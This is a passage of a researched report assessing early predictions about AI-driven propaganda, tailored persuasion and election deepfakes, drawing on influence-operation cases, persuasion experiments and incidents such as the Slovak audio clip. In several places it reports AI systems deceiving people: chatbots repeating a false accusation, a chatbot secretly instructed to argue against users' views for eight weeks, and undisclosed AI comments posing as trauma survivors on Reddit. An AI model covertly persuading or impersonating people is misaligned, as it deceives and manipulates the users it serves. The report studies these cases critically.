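One video reached far more people. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a probably AI-generated clip that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic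 vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. The morning after the video was posted, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the claim, when little reliable reporting on it was available. The number of people who believed the video is unknown, and the view count does not measure its effect on votes.

### Output, reach and effect

| Operation | Output | Reach | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | Almost 1,000 items a week at its height, from about 400 staff | An estimated 126 million Facebook users | Disputed |
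| DCWeekly, 2023 | 2.4 times as many articles after adopting AI | Tens of thousands of accounts repeated the yacht story | The story entered a debate in Congress; a survey found the articles persuasive |
| OpenAI's five cases, 2024 | More text, with fewer errors | None above 2 on the Breakout Scale | None |
| Hired service using Claude, 2025 | More than 100 accounts | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts | None |
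| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Isolated posts, mostly copied articles | Low end of 3 on the Breakout Scale | None |
| Talarico video, 2026 | One video | More than 850,000 people in a day | Unknown |

The figures for the Internet Research Agency's output and reach come from *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* and exclude the agency's millions of tweets, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, high output did not reliably bring a large audience. The yacht story and the Talarico video reached many people because they were sensational and spread on platforms that already had large audiences, and both came from a group that had practised the technique.

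The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested that the quality of fake content might matter less than the difficulty of distributing it. Later cases mostly fit this view. Language models made it easier for propagandists to write and translate content but did not give them an audience.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of AI in propaganda in Taiwan and India. It found that AI helped people work across languages and formats and avoid detection. Many users in India were open about using AI because this reduced their legal risks. In Taiwan, people who worked against propaganda worried less about individual lies than about attempts to make some opinions seem more common than they were.

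### Has machine-made text drowned people out?

Much of the new text on the web now comes from machines. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from the web archive Common Crawl and found that AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024. Their share then levelled off at about half. Another marketing firm, Ahrefs, found some AI-generated text in 74 percent of 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025, but only 2.5 percent were entirely AI-written. Estimates of the machine-made share therefore depend on whether pages that people wrote with AI's help are counted, and on how reliable the detectors are.

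Much of this text is advertising or filler meant to attract clicks, and most of it is not propaganda. Chessen anticipated this when he predicted large amounts of machine-made speech designed "to sell, persuade, intimidate, distract, entertain". But much less of it reaches readers than appears in the archive. Graphite found that 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results were human-written.

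Figures for accounts are older and less reliable. In 2017 Varol, Ferrara and colleagues estimated that between 9 and 15 percent of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. It is hard to tell whether that share has grown, because X, as Twitter is now called, ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. Meta put fake accounts at about 3 percent of Facebook's monthly users in late 2024, though it has an interest in reporting a low number. The security company Imperva reported that automated programs produced 51 percent of all web traffic in 2024, but that figure mostly reflects software that fetches pages, such as search crawlers and price checkers, rather than software that posts messages.

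These sources do not show machine-made speech drowning out human conversation, at least up to 2025. People can also flood a discussion deliberately without a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. In early 2022 the Clemson University researchers Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who later worked on the DCWeekly study, reported that fake accounts were flooding #GenocideGames, a hashtag for critics of the Beijing Winter Olympics. Twitter removed many of the posts.

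### Do we only see the clumsy ones?

AI companies learn about propagandists who use their products and get caught, often because they are careless. The DCWeekly operators published the model's notes, and others published refusals. A more careful group could run a small model on its own computers, where no company can close its account. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that such models can keep up consistent personas on ordinary hardware, which makes automated propaganda feasible for individuals. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes users of accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement who continued with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help.

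The usual measure, the Breakout Scale, may also miss some successes. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral, not those that work through quiet contact with a limited number of people, such as the hired service Anthropic reported. The companies also have a reason to stress low reach, since a successful campaign would embarrass them. Fewer people may now be watching for these campaigns, too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the midterms.

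GoLaxy supports this argument, because leaked documents, rather than an AI company's monitoring, exposed its work. But investigators also catch successful operations. The BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly after its yacht story had spread widely, and researchers identified the source of the Talarico video within two weeks. A campaign that reaches millions also reaches journalists and rival politicians, so it is unlikely that many huge AI campaigns have gone unnoticed, though investigators may well have missed small ones aimed at particular groups.

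Consistent personas may also help investigators. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* notes that a persona whose style hardly varies is easier to recognise. Investigators will lose this advantage once operators learn to vary a persona's style.

### The grades

Chessen's prediction that AI would write propaganda and converse fluently with people is graded "came true late". ChatGPT appeared two months after the September 2022 deadline, and DCWeekly switched to AI in September 2023.

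His prediction that machines would drown out human conversation is graded "attempted without the predicted effect". Many people now publish machine-generated text in bulk, and it may have made up half of new articles since about the end of 2024, but nobody has shown that it has drowned out human conversation. The ten-year forecast, that people would be unable to tell humans from machines online, cannot be scored until September 2027, but it looks much more plausible now than it did in 2017.

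The 2018 report's warning about using AI to find and target influential people is graded "came true late", but this is the least secure grade here because it rests on the GoLaxy documents, and GoLaxy denies their account. The report's warning about floods of noise is graded "attempted without the predicted effect". The attack on the Olympics hashtag fell within the five-year limit, but it apparently used ordinary bots, and there is no good evidence that it kept people from finding the information they wanted.

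OpenAI's 2019 warnings about fake news articles and social media posts came true. OpenAI didn't say when this would happen, but the danger was much less immediate than its decision to withhold GPT-2 suggested. The first well-documented case came four and a half years later and involved a later OpenAI model. The delay can't be credited to the staged release, since nobody found attempts that it had stopped, and no known wave of abuse followed when the full model became public.

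## Messages tailored to the individual

Language models helped propagandists produce more text but seldom helped them reach more readers. Some early warnings also predicted that AI would make each message more persuasive by learning about its recipient and tailoring the wording to them.

Chessen described a system that would work out someone's personality, politics, religion and interests from online behaviour and marketing databases, and write comments and articles to fit. It would test different versions on people with similar traits and keep the ones that worked. In his bleakest scenario for the coming decade, whoever has the best tools of this kind often wins elections.

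Brundage and colleagues described a narrower scenario in which someone sends personalised disinformation to individuals in swing districts to affect how they vote. They thought that sophisticated AI might let a group send "precisely the right message at precisely the right time". The closest thing they had to evidence was a program, built by researchers at ZeroFox, that wrote tweets to match each target's interests. Many people clicked on the links in the tweets, but getting someone to click a link is much easier than changing how they vote.

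### From data to a vote

For the prediction to come true, the sender has to collect data about a person, infer a trait from the data and write a message that suits the trait. The person then has to see the message, change an opinion because of it and vote differently.

Errors at the second step are costly. Suppose that a message matched to someone's personality persuades better than a neutral one by an amount g, and that a mismatched message does worse by the same amount. If the software guesses the trait correctly with probability a, the average gain is

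a × g − (1 − a) × g = (2a − 1) × g

With a coin toss (a = 0.5) the gain is zero.

Much of the confidence in this step came from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who predicted the traits of about 58,000 volunteers from their Facebook "likes". Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. It was less accurate at predicting personality. For extraversion, the correlation between its predictions and volunteers' questionnaire scores was about 0.4. If both follow a bell curve, the model puts a person on the correct side of the average about 63 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives 0.26 × g, so an advertiser would get only about a quarter of the benefit of perfect matching.

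Language models may infer people's traits better than earlier methods did. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports success with political views, for example. But political views were already relatively easy to determine, and American campaigns can often look up a voter's party registration.

It is also uncertain how often a change of opinion changes a vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can affect what people do as well as what they think. Still, many people whose opinions shift will vote as they always have, or not vote.

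### Advertisements matched to personality

In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues published three advertising experiments on Facebook that reached about 3.5 million people. In one, they sold beauty products with two sets of advertisements, one written for extraverts and one for introverts. They aimed each set at users who had liked pages popular with that personality type, without profiling anyone individually.

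People who saw advertisements that matched their type were about 50 percent more likely to buy, but only 390 of the 3.1 million people who saw the advertisements bought anything, or about one in 8,000. At that rate, matching adds roughly one customer for every 20,000 people.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the comparison was not a proper experiment because Facebook's delivery system chose who saw each advertisement, as it did with the lumber and cashier job advertisements. Some of the difference may therefore come from who saw the advertisements rather than how well the words suited them.

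### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made personality targeting famous. By 2017 it claimed to have three to five thousand pieces of data on each person and psychological profiles of 230 million American adults. Chessen cited those claims as evidence of what was coming.

In March 2018, a month after Brundage and colleagues published their report, the Observer and the New York Times revealed where Cambridge Analytica had got some of its data. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had made a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, said the company had used the data to target people's "inner demons". Its chief executive, Alexander Nix,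 told undercover reporters from Channel 4 that it had done all the research, analysis and targeting for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

Other evidence suggests that the company was mostly good at selling itself. In 2017 its executives conceded to the New York Times that they had not used personality profiles for Trump. They had used them for Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican primaries. Kogan said the predictions were more likely to get all five of a person's main traits wrong than all five right, though he had an interest in playing the affair down. The UK's data protection regulator, which had seized the company's servers, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly common and that its own staff had doubted their accuracy.

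The misuse of the data contributed to a $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019. But nobody has shown that the profiles changed an election, so the best-known example of the danger rests largely on unproven marketing claims.

### Language models write the messages

Cambridge Analytica needed people to write an advertisement for each type of voter. Language models removed that need, and researchers began testing whether the tailoring itself made messages more persuasive.

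The first results suggested that tailoring messages could help manipulators. In one study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. The effect on how much money they offered a politician was small. People who were more liberal by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much individuals differ) offered about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages.

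In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, its odds of moving the opponent towards its side were 81 percent higher than a human debater's. Without those facts, it did about as well as the human debaters.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, however, tried tailored GPT-4 messages on 8,587 people in 2024 and found no clear advantage over untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one.

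Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the next and largest test, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

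Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained the model on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate program used all of this information to choose the most promising of several possible replies. An untailored conversation moved people by 8.5 points, and personalisation added 0.43 points on average. No version added more than one point.

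| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different further training | 3.50 |

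These numbers are good evidence against the idea that personal data is the key to persuasion. If anything, the participants' own answers gave the models more reliable information than an outsider could infer. But the test did not include the detailed psychological profiles, built from years of someone's behaviour, that Chessen imagined. Chatbots also adapt to what a person says during a conversation, so some of the advantage of conversation may come from tailoring that needs no data in advance.

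The benefit of targeting may also depend on the subject. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting clearly helped to change opinions about an immigration policy, while messages about a basic income worked whether or not they were targeted.

### Is it the facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues thought the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models made more checkable claims when told to use evidence, and conversations with more claims changed more opinions. Each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

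When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another model to make things up did not make that model more persuasive.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how conversations with a chatbot changed voters' views of candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Their study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came out in Nature the same month. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The chatbot was much less persuasive when it was forbidden to use facts.

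A replication supports only part of this. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models. Talking with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. The instruction to use facts, copied from Hackenburg's study, gave no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

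Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the techniques used. Citing named sources and numbers had no significant link with how much people's views shifted. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, had the strongest link, while arguing with them was linked to smaller shifts. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may well argue more with people who are already resisting.

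There is strong evidence that a conversation persuades better than a short message or advertisement, and that personal data adds little. It is less certain that conversations persuade better because of the facts they contain. That seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on how researchers test it, because taking facts away from a chatbot may just make it worse at conversation.

### The Reddit experiment

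Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike these participants, did not know they were in a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some of the accounts they used presented the commenter as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

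For some comments, a second language model read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers thus carried out the first steps of the predicted chain on people who did not know about it. According to their draft, 18 percent of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17 percent of generic AI comments and about 3 percent of comments by ordinary users. Personalisation therefore made almost no difference, much as in the British experiments.

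The gap in persuasiveness between AI and people is harder to interpret. Some ordinary users write their replies in a minute, and an honest person can't invent a traumatic past to win an argument. The forum's posters had also asked to hear the other side, which few voters do. The researchers never published the study or its data, so nobody else can check the figures.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers replied that telling people would have ruined the test and that they had read every comment before posting it. The university's ethics committee had warned them that the project would be exceptionally difficult and had advised them to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to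 the committee. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

### People who are not paid to listen

The Science study paid participants a fixed fee for as few as two exchanges, and they averaged seven. People in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). These experiments measure how a political conversation with an AI affects people, but not how often people would choose to have one.

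Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both covert and open persuasion. They built a chatbot resembling the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. Participants could import a file of their preferences from an AI they already used. After four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 people at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) when the conversation allowed. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

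Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved answers by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved them by 21 points.

The main obstacle was opportunity. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of people never encountered the subject. That was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The average effect is roughly

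share of people reached × effect on those reached

The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those people was 0.068, so the average effect was about 0.034. If the hidden arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The hidden arguments were therefore also weaker, which is not surprising, since the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a hidden attempt and 212 in the open conversation.

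The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people had heard the hidden arguments weeks earlier. In the Science study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded equally fast, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, roughly twice the 0.068 for people who heard the hidden arguments.

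Users of the manipulative chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. A company that pushed harder would probably get larger effects and more complaints. However, the researchers chose a subject on which they expected people to be easy to move, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

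Chatbots seem to have few chances to sway voters, because people rarely talk to them about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found that AI did better than trained people with a financial incentive to win, makes a similar point about mass persuasion. It says that messages vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so a sender may gain more from a bigger audience than from better arguments.

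### Has a campaign done it?

In December 2023 Reuters reported that Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, was using an AI caller named Ashley. It had phoned thousands of voters and used their profiles to steer each conversation towards the issues they cared about. The calls were quite close to the swing-district scenario, but Ashley told people that it was an AI and campaigned openly. Daniels lost the primary the following April, and there is no public evidence that the calls changed any votes.

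Covert cases are less well documented. The closest is GoLaxy, whose personas allegedly adapted to their audience, though no effect has been proven. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, lists mapping psychological vulnerabilities among the abilities of current AI-enabled operations, but that alone doesn't show that anyone has used this ability on voters.

A covert campaign of this kind would be hard to spot, because each person sees a different message and nobody sees them all. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. The experiments are stronger evidence that anyone who tried would have gained little from the tailoring.

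### The grades

The mechanism described by Chessen and by Brundage and colleagues is graded "came true in another form". Software has inferred people's traits from their posts and then written arguments to match those traits. It has also adapted campaign calls to voters' profiles. But the documented users were academics and an open campaign, not propagandists, and both uses came after the deadlines of September 2022 and February 2023. If GoLaxy's documents are accurate, "came true late" would be fairer.

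The prediction that tailored messages would change votes or opinions on a scale that matters is graded "attempted without the predicted effect". Chessen's scenario of elections won by the best persuasion software has until September 2027 to come true, but nothing so far suggests that it will. His prediction that chatbots would debate people and present persuasive evidence was more accurate. In experiments they do this well, even without prior information about the person.

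## Fabricated video and voice

Deepfakes worried politicians more than other kinds of AI manipulation did, probably because a fake recording of a politician taking a bribe looks like evidence, while a tailored message is still an argument that people can disagree with. Meneses quotes Senator Marco Rubio, who said that threatening the United States had once required ten aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and now required only a very realistic fake video.

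### The predictions

In July 2018 Hany Farid, an expert on forged images then at Dartmouth College, told the Associated Press that he expected to see deepfakes in that year's midterm elections and in the 2020 presidential election.

The February 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* already included a scenario in which someone creates highly realistic videos of state leaders seeming to make inflammatory comments. It also mentioned, in a single sentence, that forgeries might make it easier for people to deny true accusations.

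Chesney and Citron (2018) developed both ideas in *Deep Fakes*. They posted an early version online that July and published the article in a law journal the following year. They thought elections were especially vulnerable because voters decide within a short period and can't take the decision back. A forger would want to release a fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the candidate to disprove it. They gave a similar example from sport, where a rival releases a fake video of a promising player just as the professional draft begins. Cautious teams pick somebody else, and exposing the video later doesn't undo the damage.

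They expected such fakes to decide an election eventually, and to cast doubt on the legitimacy of many others. They also thought nobody could contain the technology, because making a fake mostly takes knowledge, which spreads easily, while making a nuclear weapon also takes materials such as plutonium.

*Deep Fakes* uses the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. It argues that this advantage grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who know that a video can be fake are more willing to believe that a real one is. The paper's own warning would therefore add slightly to the advantage.

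The US Intelligence Community (2019) came closer to giving a probability in the threat assessment it presented to the Senate on January 29. It judged that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes or similar machine-learning technologies" in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "probably" as a 55 to 80 percent chance. On the same page of the threat assessment, the agencies wrote that adversaries "almost certainly" would run online influence operations, which means 95 to 99 percent. By these definitions, they were much less sure about deepfakes than about propaganda in general. The percentages are only a guide to what the agencies meant, because analysts may not follow the official framework. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that it was used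 in only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst had written and edited.

Most of these warnings were about foreign governments. *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* (2019), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, instead suggests that the greatest threat may come from inside the country, and from the private sector rather than from states.

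### How to forge a face or a voice

The face-swapping programs of 2017 and 2018 had three parts. An encoder, E, compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers. Two decoders, D₁ and D₂, turn such a list back into a picture, one for each of the two people involved. Given pictures x of the first person and y of the second, training adjusts all three parts to make

(difference between D₁(E(x)) and x) + (difference between D₂(E(y)) and y)

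as small as possible. Because both people share the encoder, the list of numbers comes to record what their faces have in common, such as expression, angle and lighting. Each decoder learns what one person looks like. To make the fake, the forger puts a frame of the first person through the second person's decoder:

fake frame = D₂(E(x))

The result has the second person's face and the first person's expression.

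This method needs many pictures of both people. Chesney and Citron describe a New York Times reporter who used a free program, FakeApp, to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He supplied 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, but the video was only semi-realistic. With help from someone experienced in blending faces, he then made a realistic video of himself as the television host Jimmy Kimmel. Celebrities and politicians were the easiest targets because there was so much footage of them.

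Later programs learned from large collections of faces or voices in advance, so they needed very little from each new target. By 2023, a free program called Roop could swap a face using a single photograph, and researchers at Microsoft had built a system that could imitate a voice after hearing three seconds of it. A forger could now copy the face or voice of almost anyone who had posted a picture or a video.

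Reported cases rose at about the same time. Abraham and colleagues counted 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, with almost none before 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, they dated the change to March 2022 and linked it to the release of Roop and a similar program, FaceFusion. But both programs came out in 2023, so the unadjusted numbers fit that explanation better. Growing press interest in AI may also explain part of the rise.

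### Elections from 2018 to 2024

Deepfakes played a smaller part than expected in both elections Farid named. They were absent from the 2018 midterms, so Hwang won his bet with Crootof, and they barely featured in 2020. The technology was already good enough to fool people. In an online quiz that Meneses cites, 49 percent of visitors took a synthetically altered face of Richard Nixon for the real one, and 65 percent believed the voice was real. But two of the best-known political deepfakes of the 2020 US campaign were advertisements by the advocacy group RepresentUs, in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they were damaging their own democracy without outside help.

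In India, a party used the technology on its own candidate. The day before the Delhi election in February 2020, two videos appeared in which Manoj Tiwari, the Delhi leader of India's governing party, the BJP, urged people to vote for the party. The BJP had commissioned them so that Tiwari would appear to speak to voters in English and Haryanvi, a regional language.

#### Zelensky

On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The head sat oddly on the body and the voice sounded wrong. Zelensky rejected the video the same day, social media companies removed copies, and there is no sign that any soldier surrendered because of it.

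The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try this. Unlike in the American elections, there was an actual attempt that a warning may have helped to defeat, though the video was so poor that it would probably have failed anyway. A more convincing fake of a head of state circulated in April 2024, a recording in which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines seemed to order military action against China.

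#### Slovakia

The Slovak case comes closest to what Chesney and Citron described. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, and a well-known journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both quickly denied it, but Slovakia bans media discussion of the election just before the vote, so the denials could not spread as widely as they would have a week earlier. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and newspapers abroad asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake.

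de Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that this explanation leaves out most of Slovak politics. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in the country since at least 2010, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and many people felt a long-standing attachment to Russia. More than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Commentators had made much of the fact that Šimečka led in the exit polls, but Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and were less willing to answer them.

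More simply, the gap between the exit polls and the result can't measure the clip's effect, because the clip had already been circulating for two days when pollsters questioned people leaving the polling stations. Anyone who had abandoned Šimečka because of it would have told the pollsters they had voted for someone else.

Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead. To decide who came first, the clip would have had to move roughly one voter in forty from Šimečka's party to Fico's, or twice as many from Šimečka's party to other parties or to not voting. That is a lot for one recording, especially one that seems to have spread widely on pro-Fico channels on the messaging app Telegram, whose followers were unlikely to vote for Šimečka anyway. The clip may have encouraged some of them to turn out.

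De Nadal and Jančárik do not conclude that the clip was harmless. Researchers can't easily see what people share in private messages, and several prominent Slovak politicians passed the recording on. A politician who does this can gain from the fake and later claim to have believed it. Nobody has measured how many votes the clip changed, and it probably can't be measured now.

#### New Hampshire

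In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, about 20,000 people got the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, was behind it. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording and said he wanted to show how dangerous the technology was.

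Biden won the primary easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The case is still rather alarming because one person could imitate a president to thousands of voters for less than the price of a newspaper advertisement.

#### The 2024 presidential campaign

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected deepfakes that circulated on social media around the 2024 US presidential election. They started with 414 items from fact-checkers, an academic database and news alerts. After removing those that were no longer online, fell outside May to December or did not come from a major social network, they had 231. Of these, 169 were images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips. They counted a video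 with fake sound as both a video and an audio clip.

Donald Trump appeared in 111 of the deepfakes and Kamala Harris in 79. Elon Musk, who was not a candidate, appeared in 38, almost twice as many as Biden. These counts don't show whom the deepfakes were meant to hurt, since some people make flattering fakes of politicians they like.

The researchers found that deepfakes clustered around major campaign events. Of the days within a week of a new deepfake, 70 percent were within a week of a major campaign event, compared with 21 percent of other days. But this pattern arose partly because the campaign ended. After election day there were no more major campaign events, and people had less reason to make election deepfakes.

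The deepfakes were also heavily clustered in August, with 149 of the 231, nearly two-thirds, falling on six days between August 14 and August 20. The Democratic convention opened around then and may have been part of the reason. Another likely reason is that Musk's company xAI had just released an image generator with few restrictions to paying users of X. If so, the supply of tools influenced the timing at least as much as the political calendar did.

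These 231 items are only those that fact-checkers and journalists noticed, so there were certainly more. Postiglione and colleagues found that likes, comments and shares rose before major events, but they did not test whether anyone believed the fakes or voted differently because of them.

### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 American campaigns and their supporters were openly using the technology. Gerbo (2026), in a May video report for The Washington Times, described an advertisement against Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky. AI-made pictures showed him holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and checking into a hotel. A political action committee paid for the advertisement and included a small notice that AI had made the images. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton attacked Senator John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican nomination,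 with an AI-made clip of Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star running for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared in one advertisement as Batman.

The national parties had started earlier. In October 2025 the Republican committee for Senate elections released a video of a fake Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words from an interview the real Schumer had given to a news site. The early warnings did not consider fabricated footage of an accurate quotation.

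Lower production costs explain a good deal of this. An advertising executive told The Washington Times that AI had cut the cost of producing a television spot from $10,000 to $15,000 to as little as $50. The executive's company sells such services, so the lower figure is probably the best case. A bill in Congress would ban knowingly using AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to deceive voters, but as of May it was still in committee.

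Massie lost his primary by 10 percentage points. The newspaper's political reporter, Seth McLaughlin, called it "quite debatable" whether the advertisement had contributed. The advertisement was one of many in the most expensive House race ever for advertising, and Massie's opponent had millions of dollars behind him. Many viewers also presumably took these advertisements as exaggeration, as they would a cartoon. Researchers at the University of Florida worry more about older people, who tend to trust what they see on television.

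Foreign groups were active too, as the probably AI-made video of James Talarico showed in October, but Americans' advertisements about one another were far easier to find.

### Are fake videos more convincing?

The argument that deepfakes are especially dangerous depends on people believing what they see. In autumn 2020 the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this on 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a comedy sketch with an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or only the real news.

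According to WashU, the video deceived 42 percent of the people who saw it, compared with 44 percent for audio and 42 percent for text. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the other fakes did, but the difference could have been due to chance. It lowered them no more than the attack advertisement did.

In a second task, the same people tried to pick out deepfakes among eight news videos. The most sensational fake, in which Trump announced his resignation, was the easiest to spot, and 89 percent recognised it. Only 21 percent recognised that a short clip of Hillary Clinton making an unexciting point about tax was fake. Chesney and Citron's imagined forger needs a fake shocking enough to change votes, but fewer people believe a fake the more shocking it is.

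The experiment's videos date from 2020, and today's are better, so video may have gained an advantage over text since then. Participants also saw the fake only once, in a survey, without friends or politicians vouching for it. Still, more than two in five people believed a false scandal from a written story alone, which suggests most of the danger existed before deepfakes.

### Can liars call real videos fake?

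The same experiment gave some support to the other half of Chesney and Citron's warning. People often rejected real videos that embarrassed their own side. Half of Republicans, but only 20 percent of Democrats, believed genuine footage of Barack Obama that seemed to hint at a post-election deal with Russia's president, though no one had told viewers to doubt it.

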